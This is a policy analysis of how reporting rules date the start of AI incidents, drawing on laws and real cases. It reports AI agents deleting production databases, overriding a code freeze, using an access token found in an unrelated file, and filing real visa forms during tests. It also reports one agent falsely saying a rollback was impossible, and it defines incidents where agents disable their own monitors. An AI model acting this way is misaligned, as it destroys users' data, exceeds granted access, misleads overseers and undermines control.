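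The event that starts the 72 hours has changed between versions of the law. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 counted from when a developer learned of an incident, or learned facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one had occurred. Days after the signing, Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, quoted a rule that counted from when the developer determined that an incident had occurred. Their article predates the 2026 amendment, so a developer preparing for January should rely on the amended statute for the starting point.

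The two wordings can set deadlines several days apart. Suppose a developer's engineers have logs by Tuesday at 17:00 that would convince any reasonable reader that a reportable incident occurred, but the safety committee doesn't decide until Friday at 17:00. The report is due on Friday at 17:00 if the clock starts when the developer has sufficient facts, but not until Monday if it starts when the developer determines that an incident occurred. The June wording leaves less room for delay, because a developer can have enough facts for a reasonable belief before it is ready to state a conclusion.

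### What federal officials asked for in October 2026

The federal government had no comparable deadline when Anthropic disclosed in October that its models had taken unauthorised actions during tests. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. The copy did not load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August, and the department processed none of them.

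The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new task force named with the administration's term for AI, responded that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and remedy any harm. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) relays an Axios report that the task force called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. Its statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported the following week that the task force had adopted its charter. According to Hoefer, it put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a reporting process.

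The task force's demand for "immediate" disclosure does not specify when the clock starts. Anthropic told the State Department on Thursday 8 October. That report was about five months late if the clock started with the first application, but it may have been prompt if the clock started when Anthropic understood what its model had done. Until Michael's process specifies a starting point, companies have to choose one themselves.

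On 16 October, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a more detailed document, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, and its ten practices include notifying the government, coordinating with affected parties and keeping evidence. Johnson (2026) confirms in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the practices are voluntary.

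The document introduces the "control incident", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's task limits or means of oversight, whether or not anyone outside is affected. An agent that disables its own monitor has caused a control incident even if it does nothing else. This places the onset close to the first deviation, usually earlier than Article 73 would. The definition separately covers near misses, which are events that presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

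Instructions from an attacker don't count as the agent's own deviation. If hidden text on a web page directs an agent to send money, NIST, NSA and CISA treat the payment as instructed and do not regard it as the primary cause of a control incident, though it may still be a cybersecurity incident. The classification therefore depends partly on whether the agent acted alone or followed an attacker, which the operator may not know at first.

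Four days later, an NSA press release (2026) instead described significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. An agent that disabled a monitor inside a sealed test would meet the joint document's definition but might not fit the press release's description. The joint document is the better guide because it gives a full definition and expressly includes incidents without outside effects.

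NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin, lists three of the institute's next tasks: updating its incident response guidelines, improving information sharing, and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. Clearer responsibilities could help settle whose knowledge starts a reporting clock.

### Awareness and determination in older laws

Data protection and securities regulators have for years used different rules for when the reporting clock starts. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation that controls personal data must notify the regulator of a breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national regulators, regards an organisation as aware once it has a reasonable degree of certainty that a security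 incident has compromised personal data. The organisation may carry out a short investigation before the clock starts to find out whether a breach occurred.

The same regulation lets an organisation supply information in phases, much as Article 73 allows an incomplete first report. A firm that processes data for a controlling organisation must tell it about a breach without undue delay, and the Board treats the controlling organisation as aware once it has been told. The deployer and provider of an AI agent have a similar relationship, except that under the AI Act information usually travels from customer to supplier.

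US securities law starts the clock later. Since 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required listed companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material. An incident is material, roughly, if a reasonable investor would consider it important. The SEC chose this starting point partly because a company that has just discovered an intrusion may not know how bad it is. An early notice about a trivial intrusion could mislead investors.

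The laptop case can illustrate these clocks, although none of the laws would cover the overspend itself. The firm became aware on Thursday 12 March at 09:15 and made its determination on Monday 16 March at 16:00.

| Clock | Deadline in the laptop case |
| --- | --- |
| 72 hours from awareness (EU data protection) | Sunday 15 March, 09:15 |
| 72 hours from determination (New York, as quoted in December 2025) | Thursday 19 March, 16:00 |
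| Four business days from determination (US securities) | Friday 20 March |
| 15 days from awareness (Article 73) | Friday 27 March |

The awareness clock in the first row runs out before the firm has decided whether it has anything to report. Clocks that start at determination avoid this problem, but the firm could gain a week by holding its meeting a week later. The 15-day clock gives the firm time to investigate, and the firm can't extend it by delaying a meeting. However, the regulator may hear nothing for two weeks, which is too long if the agent is still making purchases.

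The SEC limits stalling by requiring companies to make the determination "without unreasonable delay" after discovery. When it adopted the rule, it gave the example of a board committee that deliberately puts off its meeting. But if a company took nine days, an outsider would find it hard to prove that five would have been enough.

Starting the clock at a finding of materiality suits investors, who need to know whether an incident affects a company's value. Safety regulators may need to warn other users of the same agent before anyone has measured the damage, and an early report that turns out to be wrong does them comparatively little harm. A rule that starts the clock at awareness of the incident and allows an incomplete first report suits them better.

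### Knowledge the organisation should have had

As the laptop case suggested, a clock that starts when an organisation becomes aware of an incident gives it no incentive to look for incidents, however short the deadline. The organisation may even save money by not looking, because it avoids the expense of monitoring and the duty to report what it finds. Hoefer adds that a candid report could also help a plaintiff or prosecutor, because it records what the company knew and when.

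Another of Anthropic's disclosures shows how much time can pass before a clock starts. According to Hoefer, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting the tip. Most of that time passed before detection, so a clock that started with actual knowledge would not have counted it. There is no sign that Anthropic avoided looking, but the clock would also have left out the time before detection for a company that did.

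The problem is not confined to one company. Johnson writes that many researchers at leading AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes from test environments may have occurred over the summer. This is a guess about unrecorded events, but it suggests that a reporting deadline that applies only to known incidents could miss a large share of escapes.

Lawmakers can answer the objection by imputing knowledge, which means treating an organisation as knowing what it would have found with reasonable care. The US rule on health data breaches under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) already treats a breach as discovered on the first day the organisation knew of it, or "by exercising reasonable diligence would have known". The organisation must then notify the affected people without unreasonable delay and within 60 days.

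The rule also treats an organisation as knowing whatever any member of its workforce or any of its agents knows, apart from the person who committed the breach. "Agent" here has its older legal meaning, a person or firm that acts on another's behalf. In the laptop case, the bookkeeper's discovery on Wednesday would start the clock. If a careful firm would have checked large payments the morning after they were made, the clock would start earlier, on Thursday 5 March.

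This rule is harder to apply to an alert from an AI monitor. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models and helps check how companies supervise theirs. Johnson reports that its president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that AI companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain models under test. A monitor is not a person, so its alert alone probably does not count as knowledge. But a diligent company would read serious alerts, so a court could start the clock soon after one arrived. A company could not delay the clock by switching off alerts that a diligent company would have kept on.

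Imputing knowledge to a company is difficult because an agent can produce millions of log entries, and the one that mattered looks obvious after an accident. Regulators would need a standard for how much monitoring is reasonable, and the practices recommended by NIST, NSA and CISA could be a starting point. These agencies ask developers to monitor for unexpected activity, check that the monitors work, and set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents. A developer without such a channel could hardly argue that it couldn't have received a complaint from the Philadelphia police. The standard would also have to differ between companies, because a provider often can't see what a deployer's agent does.

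A worse problem is that the deadline may pass before anyone actually knows about an incident. If the law allows 15 days and a regulator decides that a diligent developer would have found an incident on 1 July, a developer that finds it on 20 September is already more than two months late. It has a reason not to report, because a report would reveal a violation that nobody else has noticed. HIPAA's 60-day limit reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, and a 72-hour limit would make it much worse.

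Legislators can avoid that problem by treating late reporting and inadequate monitoring as separate violations. The reporting clock would start when the company actually becomes aware of an incident, and inadequate monitoring would carry its own penalty, preferably a lower one for a company that comes forward. The AI Act contains parts of this design, since it requires providers of high-risk systems to run a post-market monitoring system. SB 53 has a weaker version, which requires large frontier developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents and to comply with what they publish. A developer can therefore limit its monitoring obligations by promising little.

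## When a single agent action does the damage

An agent can delete a company's database with a single command, and the start of the harm can still be hard to date. An investigator could choose any of seven moments:

- the instruction that set the agent to work
- the grant of access to whatever it damaged
- the agent's decision to act
- the tool call, which is the command the agent sends to another program
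- the effect of that command
- the failure of recovery, when undoing the effect becomes impossible
- the loss to a person

The first deviation is often the tool call, the point of no return is when recovery fails, and the first damage is usually the loss to a person. The agent's decision is harder to place. Ezell and colleagues divide an agent's work into observation, understanding, decision-making and action, and an error at any step can cause an incident. An agent that mistakes a live database for a test copy has made an error before it sends a command or changes anything.

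Agents deleted the live databases of three small companies between July 2025 and April 2026, and each company's founder described the event publicly. Their accounts give the hour of some of the seven moments but not even the date of others.

### Replit, July 2025

Replit is a service that lets people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent. Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, was testing it when the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). Lemkin had declared a code freeze, with an instruction that Tom's Hardware quotes as "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission".

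The freeze makes the first deviation easy to identify, because any change without permission would break it, but the time of that deviation is harder to establish. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) reproduces a post in which Lemkin wondered whether Replit had deleted the database "between my last session and now". The deletion therefore probably fell between two working sessions, but the press accounts don't give the time of either one. Lemkin announced the loss on 18 July, in a post that The Stack reproduces, and the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page uses the same date, but 18 July is only the latest date on which the deletion could have happened.

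Lemkin's diary of the project doesn't establish the day either. Tom's Hardware places the discovery on "Day 9", while The Register dates his "Day 7" post to 17 July. Day 9 would then be 19 July, a day after he announced the deletion. He may have posted the Day 7 entry late.

After the deletion, the agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. On 19 July he wrote that the rollback had worked. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already listed database changes as reversible by rollback. An investigator who relied on the agent's statement would have wrongly recorded the loss as permanent.

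Replit could probably supply the missing times, because it should hold the logs of both the agent and the database. Lemkin had built the app entirely on Replit's platform and used its database, according to a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*.

### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course provider DataTalks.Club, published a much better timeline in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026). At about 22:00 on Thursday 26 February, he started moving another website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS, using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. The agent used Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and records what it manages in a "state file". Grigorev had left that file on his old computer. Without it, Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as missing and began to build it again.

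Grigorev stopped the process and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied his old Terraform files to the new computer so the agent could compare the two sets of resources. The agent unpacked them and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform. It then said it would run Terraform's "destroy" command because this would be cleaner. Grigorev thought that sounded logical and let it continue. At about 23:00 the command deleted the platform, including a database with two and a half years of students' work.

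Fortune (2026) traces the root cause to the set-up mistake on the new laptop, which would put the start at 22:00 or earlier. The start could be set even earlier, at Grigorev's decision to run both projects on shared infrastructure. Claude had advised against it, but he wanted to save $5 to $10 a month. Neither the mistake nor the decision harmed anyone that evening. The first deviation was arguably the replacement of the state file, since Grigorev had supplied the old files only for comparison. He didn't notice the replacement, and his timeline has no time for it. The destroy command caused the first damage.

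Even these clock times are approximate. In his timeline, Grigorev puts the deletion at about 23:00 and the restoration at about 22:00 the next day, 23 hours later, but in his text he writes that AWS restored the backup exactly 24 hours after the deletion. An error of an hour would hardly affect a 15-day deadline, but it could matter a great deal to anyone trying to match his account with AWS's logs.

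### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use to manage bookings. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a problem with login credentials while working in a test environment. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud host. Crane reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* (2026) that the agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send one command, which deleted the live database and its backups in nine seconds.

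Jer Crane, the founder, had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it also permitted deletions. He had granted this access before the task that went wrong. Like the switched-off confirmation step in the laptop case, the grant helps explain the damage but doesn't mark its start.

Crane gives no clock time for the deletion, but he writes that it happened in the afternoon, more than 30 hours earlier. In *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, Leib (2026) dates Crane's post to Saturday 25 April. If Crane posted before midnight in the same time zone, the agent sent the command between noon and 18:00 on Friday.

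Public databases and press reports give different dates for the deletion. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* gives 24 April, The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup's Entire Database in 9 Seconds* gives 25 April, and the OECD's entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), is dated 27 April. Crane's account supports 24 April. The Deep Dive may have used the date of his post.

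| Candidate start | Replit | DataTalks.Club | PocketOS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction | Time unknown | Between about 22:00 and 23:00, 26 February | Time unknown |
| Grant of access | Time unknown | Time unknown | Before the task, date unknown |
| Agent's decision | Time unknown | Shortly before 23:00 | Time unknown |
| Tool call | No later than 18 July | About 23:00 | Afternoon of 24 April |
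| Effect | No later than 18 July | About 23:00 | Within nine seconds of the call |
| Failure of recovery | Never happened | Never happened | Never happened |
| Loss to a person | Unclear | About 23:00, when the platform went down | 24 April for PocketOS, 25 April for its customers |

All three founders had reason to think their data was gone, and all three got it back. The agent told Lemkin so. Grigorev could see no backups in his AWS account, although support staff found one on their side at about 00:30. Crane could find only a three-month-old backup, and for more than a day Railway couldn't tell him whether it could recover anything newer. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee had told another customer, who lost a volume on 13 April, that such deletions were permanent.

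Under a rule that dated harm from the failure of recovery, none of these cases would therefore have a start date. A founder who applied the rule on the first night would probably have recorded a date and later had to withdraw it.

### Deleted data that comes back

On Monday 27 April, Crane wrote that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* (2026). The recovery raises the question of whether the deletion was a harmful incident or only a near miss.

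A deletion that is fully reversed could reasonably count as a near miss. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts an event as a near miss if it did not "ultimately" result in harm, and a company that recovers everything ends up with the data it had before. The AI Act also requires a disruption of critical infrastructure to be irreversible before it counts as serious. Software users undo mistakes all the time, so a regulator that treated every reversed deletion as harm would receive many trivial reports. It would also treat a company with excellent backups the same as one with none.

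But restoring data doesn't undo the harm people suffered while it was missing. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars from companies that no longer had their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those companies rebuild their records from payment histories, calendars and emails. Grigorev's students couldn't use their course platform for most of a day, and he now pays about 10% more for AWS because he bought faster support that night.

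The OECD's monitor classified the harm to PocketOS and its customers as "realized, not just potential". Its automated explanation relies mainly on the lost reservations and records, but that reason is weaker now that Railway has recovered them, and the disruption on Saturday is a better one. The entry also mentions a 30-hour outage, but Crane said he had waited 30 hours for an answer about recovery. His customers were already working from the old backup when he wrote.

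The best test of harm is whether anyone went without something they needed before the data was restored. The PocketOS and DataTalks.Club incidents clearly meet this test. The Replit case is closer to a near miss, because the published accounts describe little loss beyond Lemkin's time and trouble. Where there was harm, recovering the data ends the data loss but does not change when the harm began. For PocketOS, the harm began on Friday afternoon if the company's loss of its own database counts, or on Saturday morning if only the rental companies' trouble does.

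A company may have to report before it knows whether lost data can be recovered. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes of the deletion. A 72-hour reporting period starting then would have ended on Monday afternoon, the day he learned of the recovery. An accurate report could have described either a catastrophic loss of data or a temporary disruption, depending on the hour it was filed. This is another reason to accept incomplete first reports and let companies correct them.

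Railway now gives customers 48 hours to undo a volume deletion, whether they make it through the website or by a command sent directly from software. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (2026), explains that the 48 hours previously applied only to website deletions, while software commands took effect at once. If the new rule had applied in April, Crane could have reversed the deletion within minutes, before any rental company opened on Saturday. The tool call would have been the same, but there would have been little or no damage to assign a date to.

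### Code that fails weeks later

The three deletions took effect almost immediately, but an agent's mistake can go unnoticed for weeks before it hurts anyone. Suppose a payroll company's coding agent rewrites the bonus calculation on 4 May and makes an error. The company starts using the code on 11 May but pays no bonuses until 30 June, when the error causes it to underpay 200 employees.

Wei and Heim use a different term for what happened on each of these dates. A hazard is a flawed condition in a system, here the faulty code of 4 May. It becomes a "situation" when the system comes into contact with the outside world, as it did on 11 May, and a harm event when somebody suffers harm, as happened on 30 June.

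30 June is the better date for the start of the harm, because a tester could have found and fixed the error on 29 June, and every employee would have received the right amount. A case could be made for 4 May, since the agent did nothing wrong after that day and the underpayment followed automatically. But the earlier dates belong in the explanation of the harm's cause, along with the names of whoever reviewed the code.

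A regulator may also want to limit how late a consequence can appear and still count as part of the same event. US aviation rules classify an injury as fatal only if the person dies within 30 days of the accident (eCFR, *§ 830.2 Definitions*). This excludes a death on day 31, even if the accident clearly caused it, but investigators don't have to keep a case open for years before they can classify it.

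The 30 days run from the accident, even if a mechanic made the fatal mistake months earlier. A limit for AI agents should work the same way. A 30-day limit that ran from the day the agent wrote the payroll code would exclude the underpayment, which came 57 days later. If the limit ran from the first wrong payment, it would cover an employee who missed a rent payment in July because of the shortfall.

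### Windows around a crash or a flight

Road and aviation regulators avoid some arguments about cause by setting a time window around the event. A company can't escape the rule by showing that the machine had stopped acting moments before the damage.

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), requires carmakers and operators of automated vehicles to report certain crashes. The current order, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It covers a crash if driving automation was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended, so a crash is still covered if the car hands control to its driver two seconds before impact. A failed attempt to switch the automation on also counts as engagement.

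Companies must report the most serious crashes, such as those that kill or hospitalize someone, within five days of receiving notice. Notice includes a customer's complaint or a news story, even if the company hasn't verified it, so the five days can start earlier than they would under a rule that requires reasonable certainty. The 30-second window only determines which crashes a company must report, and the harm still begins at the impact or later.

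Grigorev's new working method shows how a similar window would apply to an agent that hands back control. He no longer lets Claude Code run Terraform commands, and instead has a plan generated, reviews it and runs the commands himself. If the agent proposed another mistaken deletion, Grigorev would carry it out himself. A 30-second rule would cover the deletion if he ran the command at once but not if he spent ten minutes checking it first, so the rule would miss incidents involving the most careful users.

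A thirty-second window makes sense for a car because whatever the automation was doing half a minute before a crash is likely to be relevant. An agent's action can take far longer to cause a loss. In the laptop case, the agent sent the order 43 hours and 40 minutes before the bank transferred the money. A longer window would include that payment, but also many events to which the agent contributed nothing.

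The order's treatment of failed attempts would be more useful to copy than its 30-second window. A reporting rule for agents could cover any damage from a command that an agent ran, tried to run or proposed, no matter how long a person waited before carrying it out. Such a rule would require a record of proposals as well as actions, but it would cover agents that leave the final step to someone else.

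Aviation definitions of an accident cover the whole period of operation. Under the US definition, an aircraft accident must happen between the time anyone boards intending to fly and the time everyone has left the aircraft, and it must cause death, serious injury or substantial damage. For an unmanned aircraft, the period runs from when it is activated for flight until it is deactivated at the end of the mission. Under the international definition, as given in SKYbrary's *Accident*, the period for an unmanned aircraft instead runs from when it is ready to move until it has come to rest and its main engine is off.

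An agent that hands control back in the middle of a task would still be in its operating period, just as a flight continues after the pilot switches off the autopilot. The rule would therefore cover a mistaken deletion whether Grigorev reviewed the plan for ten minutes or two hours, a clear advantage over the 30-second window.

It is hard to tell when an agent's operation ends. Lemkin apparently wasn't at work when Replit's agent deleted his database, so the period of operation would have to depend on the agent's activity, not the user's presence. The purchasing agent's task might end when the supplier accepts the order or when the laptops arrive, and probably only the later ending would include the payment. For an agent that handles refunds all year, the operation never ends, so everything that happened to its company would fall inside the period. The rule would then depend entirely on the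 requirement that an accident be "associated with" the operation.

Neither window would cover the payroll error. The agent finished its work on 4 May, and by 30 June only its code was running. A regulator could extend the operating period for as long as anything the agent wrote is in use, but some of that code may run for decades. For delayed effects, a rule based on cause, such as the AI Act's, works better than a window.

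### Records needed to date an action

Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping three kinds of record, which together can date most of the seven moments. An activity log records the inputs and outputs of the model and its surrounding software, with timestamps and session identifiers. System documentation identifies the exact version of the agent and lists changes to it. Tool information covers what the agent could do with each tool, how it gained access, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after use.

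No single company is likely to hold all of this. The table also lists backup records and evidence of loss, which are usually found outside the agent's own system.

| Moment | Best record | Likely holder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction | User's prompt in the activity log | The agent's developer or deployer |
| Grant of access | Permissions, accounts and access tokens | The user and the tool's operator |
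| Agent's decision | Reasoning written before the action | The agent's developer or deployer |
| Tool call | Activity log and the tool's own request log | The developer or deployer, and the tool's operator |
| Effect | Tool's state before and after the call | The tool's operator |
| Failure of recovery | Backup and deletion records | The tool's operator |
| Loss to a person | Accounts, bookings and complaints | The person or business that suffered it |

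An investigator of the PocketOS incident would probably need the prompt and reasoning from Cursor or Anthropic, the deletion request from Railway, the token's history from Crane, and records of missed bookings from the rental companies. Railway's request log would be the most useful record, because it should show when the deletion happened, to the second.

System documentation alone rarely shows when an action happened, but it can explain a change in behaviour. If the payroll company's agent had written correct code until an update on 1 May, investigators could find that update in the change log. The developer holds the log. Ezell and colleagues recommend that the developer give investigators access to the version of the agent that made the error so that they can try to reproduce it.

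The moment of the agent's decision is the hardest to establish. When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. That explanation may be right, but the agent gave it afterwards, in answer to a question. Replit's agent was wrong about whether the database could be rolled back, which is much easier to check than an agent's reason for acting. Reasoning that the agent wrote before the command is better evidence and has a timestamp, but Ezell and colleagues caution that written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced the action.

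These records also have to last until someone needs them. In 2025, Ezell and colleagues reported that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also had agreements with some approved customers to store nothing by default. With 30-day storage, the log of the payroll agent's work on 4 May would be deleted on 3 June, almost four weeks before anyone was underpaid.

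Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer for agents in riskier settings, such as those that help with financial decisions or can use a customer's account to make purchases. Payroll would be a sensible addition. Without the log, the company might still find the date of the faulty change in its code history, but not the instruction that led to it or the agent's reasoning.

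## When harm builds up from many small actions

The harm from the payroll error began on a single day, 30 June, when it first cost someone money. When harm builds up from many small actions, thousands of days could count as the start, or there may be no day on which anything serious happened.

Accumulated harm is easiest to date when it comes from repeating the same error. The refund agent that wrongly refused €40 claims made the same mistake for months. Each refusal harmed a customer on a particular day, so the main question is whether to count the refusals as one incident or thousands.

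The start of harm is harder to date when small losses add up past a threshold, because each action may be acceptable on its own. Suppose a purchasing agent may spend up to €1,000 per order and €15,000 a month. From Monday 2 March it places one order for €990 every working day. On Monday 23 March the sixteenth order brings the total to €15,840, and by the end of the month the agent has spent €21,780. The overspend began with the sixteenth order, but an investigator would want to go back to the first, because the agent was already spending faster than the monthly budget allowed.

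A standing condition is ongoing, low-level harm to many people, with no distinct beginning or end. The best-documented examples involve chatbots and their users' mental health, but agents could create one too. If shopping agents with millions of users slightly favoured certain sellers, every buyer might pay a few cents too much, and nobody could identify the first harmful purchase.

### One visa incident or twenty

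The Anthropic test model that filed real visa applications made the same error 20 times, once in May 2026 and 19 times in August. Anthropic discovered this and other incidents in late September, according to a statement by the White House task force reproduced in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026).

Public accounts don't use a consistent unit for counting incidents. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, describes the filings as a single incident. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the company's cases into four categories of behaviour, one of which is submitting a sensitive form on a real website. A category can contain several incidents, so it can't be used to determine how many occurred.

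At least four answers are defensible.

| Number of incidents | Reason | Start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | The department processed no application, so nobody suffered harm | No start date |
| One | The same model made the same error on the same website | May |
| Two | At least two months passed between the May filing and the August filings | May and August |
| Twenty | Each filing was a separate unauthorised act | One in May, 19 in August |

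Under a definition that requires harm, such as the OECD's, the filings were probably not an incident. Anthropic says that the cases in its report had "minimal real-world impact", although a strict reader might count the time that officials spent on incomplete forms as harm. The federal definition of a control incident doesn't require harm, and Hoefer thinks the filings look a lot like one. But that definition covers only "significant" uninstructed actions. If one incomplete form is too trivial to count but 19 together are significant, the incident began in August.

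If all the filings had the same cause, they are best treated as one incident that began in May. If Anthropic had noticed the May filing and repaired the test, the August filings probably wouldn't have happened. A single record that starts in May shows that missed opportunity. The case for two incidents would be stronger if the May filing came from a different fault, for example in an earlier version of the test.

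Splitting the incident would also make Anthropic's monitoring look faster. The filings went unnoticed for about four or five months if they count as one incident. If they count as 20, 19 of them went unnoticed for no more than two months, which lowers the average delay. The reporting deadline would hardly change, because a clock that starts when the company becomes aware of an incident would start in late September for all 20 if Anthropic found them together. However, if a law fined companies for each unreported incident, the way the filings were counted could determine whether there was one fine or 20.

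Anthropic has counted repeated actions as one incident before. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) counts four incidents in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. One of these incidents covers four separate runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company's website, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The visa filings would be one incident under the same practice.

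The search for those cybersecurity incidents also shows why the start of a series should stay provisional: it is only the earliest event anyone has found. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did) and found three incidents. In August it discovered that the scan had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million of these for closer review, and Anthropic found no further case as serious. The May filing is therefore best recorded as "no later than" May, unless Anthropic has searched the relevant earlier transcripts and found nothing.

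### Ten incidents and eight criteria

A reporting system that assesses every event separately may never register small harms at all. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, tried out a framework for deciding which AI incidents need an international response. An assessor checks each incident against eight criteria in sequence:

- whether AI was a cause
- whether existing rules exclude the field, as they may for military use
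- whether the incident involves help with weapons of mass destruction, the theft of a model's weights or a developer's loss of control, which call for escalation before anyone has confirmed harm
- whether the incident shares a root cause with earlier ones within a set period
- what kind of harm occurred and how severe it was, on a scale where 4 is "severe" and 5 "catastrophic"
- whether containing it requires countries to work together
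- whether permanent damage in one country has effects in others
- whether a near miss revealed a failure that could affect other systems or countries

The assessor then escalates the incident, issues an alert or discards it. An alert means that sharing information or offering support is enough.

| Incident | Outcome |
| --- | --- |
| State-backed cyber-espionage that used Claude Code | Escalate |
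| Sexualised images of real people, made with xAI's chatbot Grok | Escalate |
| Exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for agents | Alert |
| Psychological harm from conversations with chatbots | Escalate |
| Coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer | Alert |
| Alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard |
| Military targeting systems | Discard |
| OpenAI's alleged failure to warn authorities about a future school shooter | Discard |
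| Russian influence campaign | Escalate |
| Russian propaganda planted in AI training data | Escalate |

Assessing incidents one at a time would have missed both the Grok images and the psychological harm from chatbots. At the peak, Grok's users made about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. Gomez and colleagues estimate that one image might score 2 or 3 for severity, below the level needed for escalation. They assessed the images as a group under the fourth criterion, shared root cause. They did the same for the chatbot conversations. OpenAI had disclosed that roughly 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts.

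Grouping only partly solved the problem. The images and the conversations both escalated because Gomez and colleagues judged their combined severity to be at least level 4. But they report that neither case reached level 4 in any single category of harm under the scale's quantified descriptions. Both scored 3 in several categories, and the framework has no method for combining categories. The escalations therefore rest partly on the researchers' judgement that the harm was obviously severe. Another assessor who applied the scale strictly could have left both incidents below the threshold.

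The test shows that this kind of failure can happen, but not how often, and ten incidents are far too few to set a threshold. The researchers chose the incidents themselves and assessed them with their own framework. They accept that other assessors might decide differently, and propose exercises with outside participants. They also didn't run the criteria on a large set of trivial events, so nobody knows how many harmless clusters the framework would escalate. The cases overlap too, since one record in the AI Incident Database appears in both the influence campaign and the case about training data.

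### Standing conditions

Psychological harm is difficult to assess even after grouping, because an assessor can't say when it began. Gomez and colleagues classify it as a standing condition. Some users in many countries are in distress every week, so a criterion based on international spread is always met. A regulator that treated this as a trigger would be alerted constantly, while one that didn't would ignore a large harm entirely.

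The evidence suggests that such conditions exist, but it doesn't establish how much harm AI causes. The 500,000 users were about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly total, and some of them would have had the same symptoms without a chatbot. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell whether the harm in a single conversation would have happened anyway. They also cite a study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, which found a severe potential for "disempowerment" in fewer than one in 1,000, though that share rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The rise is more informative than either figure, because a constant level of distress can't explain it.

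Gomez and colleagues therefore propose that the trigger should be an abnormal change in the rate, severity or distribution of harm. Banks already monitor fraud this way. Some fraud happens every day, and a bank escalates when losses exceed a set tolerance. For AI, companies would first have to agree on categories of harm, because OpenAI's "risk factors" and Anthropic's "disempowerment potential" overlap but don't match. They would then need continuous monitoring instead of occasional studies. Regulators could not set tolerances, such as a sudden spike, a sustained increase or a fixed ceiling for one kind of harm, until both steps were done.

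This proposal makes onset easier to define. Nobody may ever know when chatbots began to worsen some users' delusions, but a company with weekly figures can estimate when the problem began to grow. But a steady harm never triggers a report, however large it is. An agent that has cheated 1% of its customers every week since launch would show no change. A fixed limit on the level of harm would catch that case, so a regulator needs one alongside any test for change.

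### Rules that add up small events

Regulators of banks, computer networks, chemical plants and medical devices already add up small events. Their rules differ on which event makes the series reportable.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers computer failures at financial firms. Article 8 of Delegated Regulation 2024/1772, which supplements it, treats recurring incidents as one major incident if they occurred at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause and together meet the criteria for a major incident. Apart from certain malicious intrusions, an incident is major if it affects critical services and passes at least two thresholds. Gomez and colleagues list several of the thresholds, including effects on more than 10% of users and losses above €100,000. Most firms must check for recurring incidents every month.

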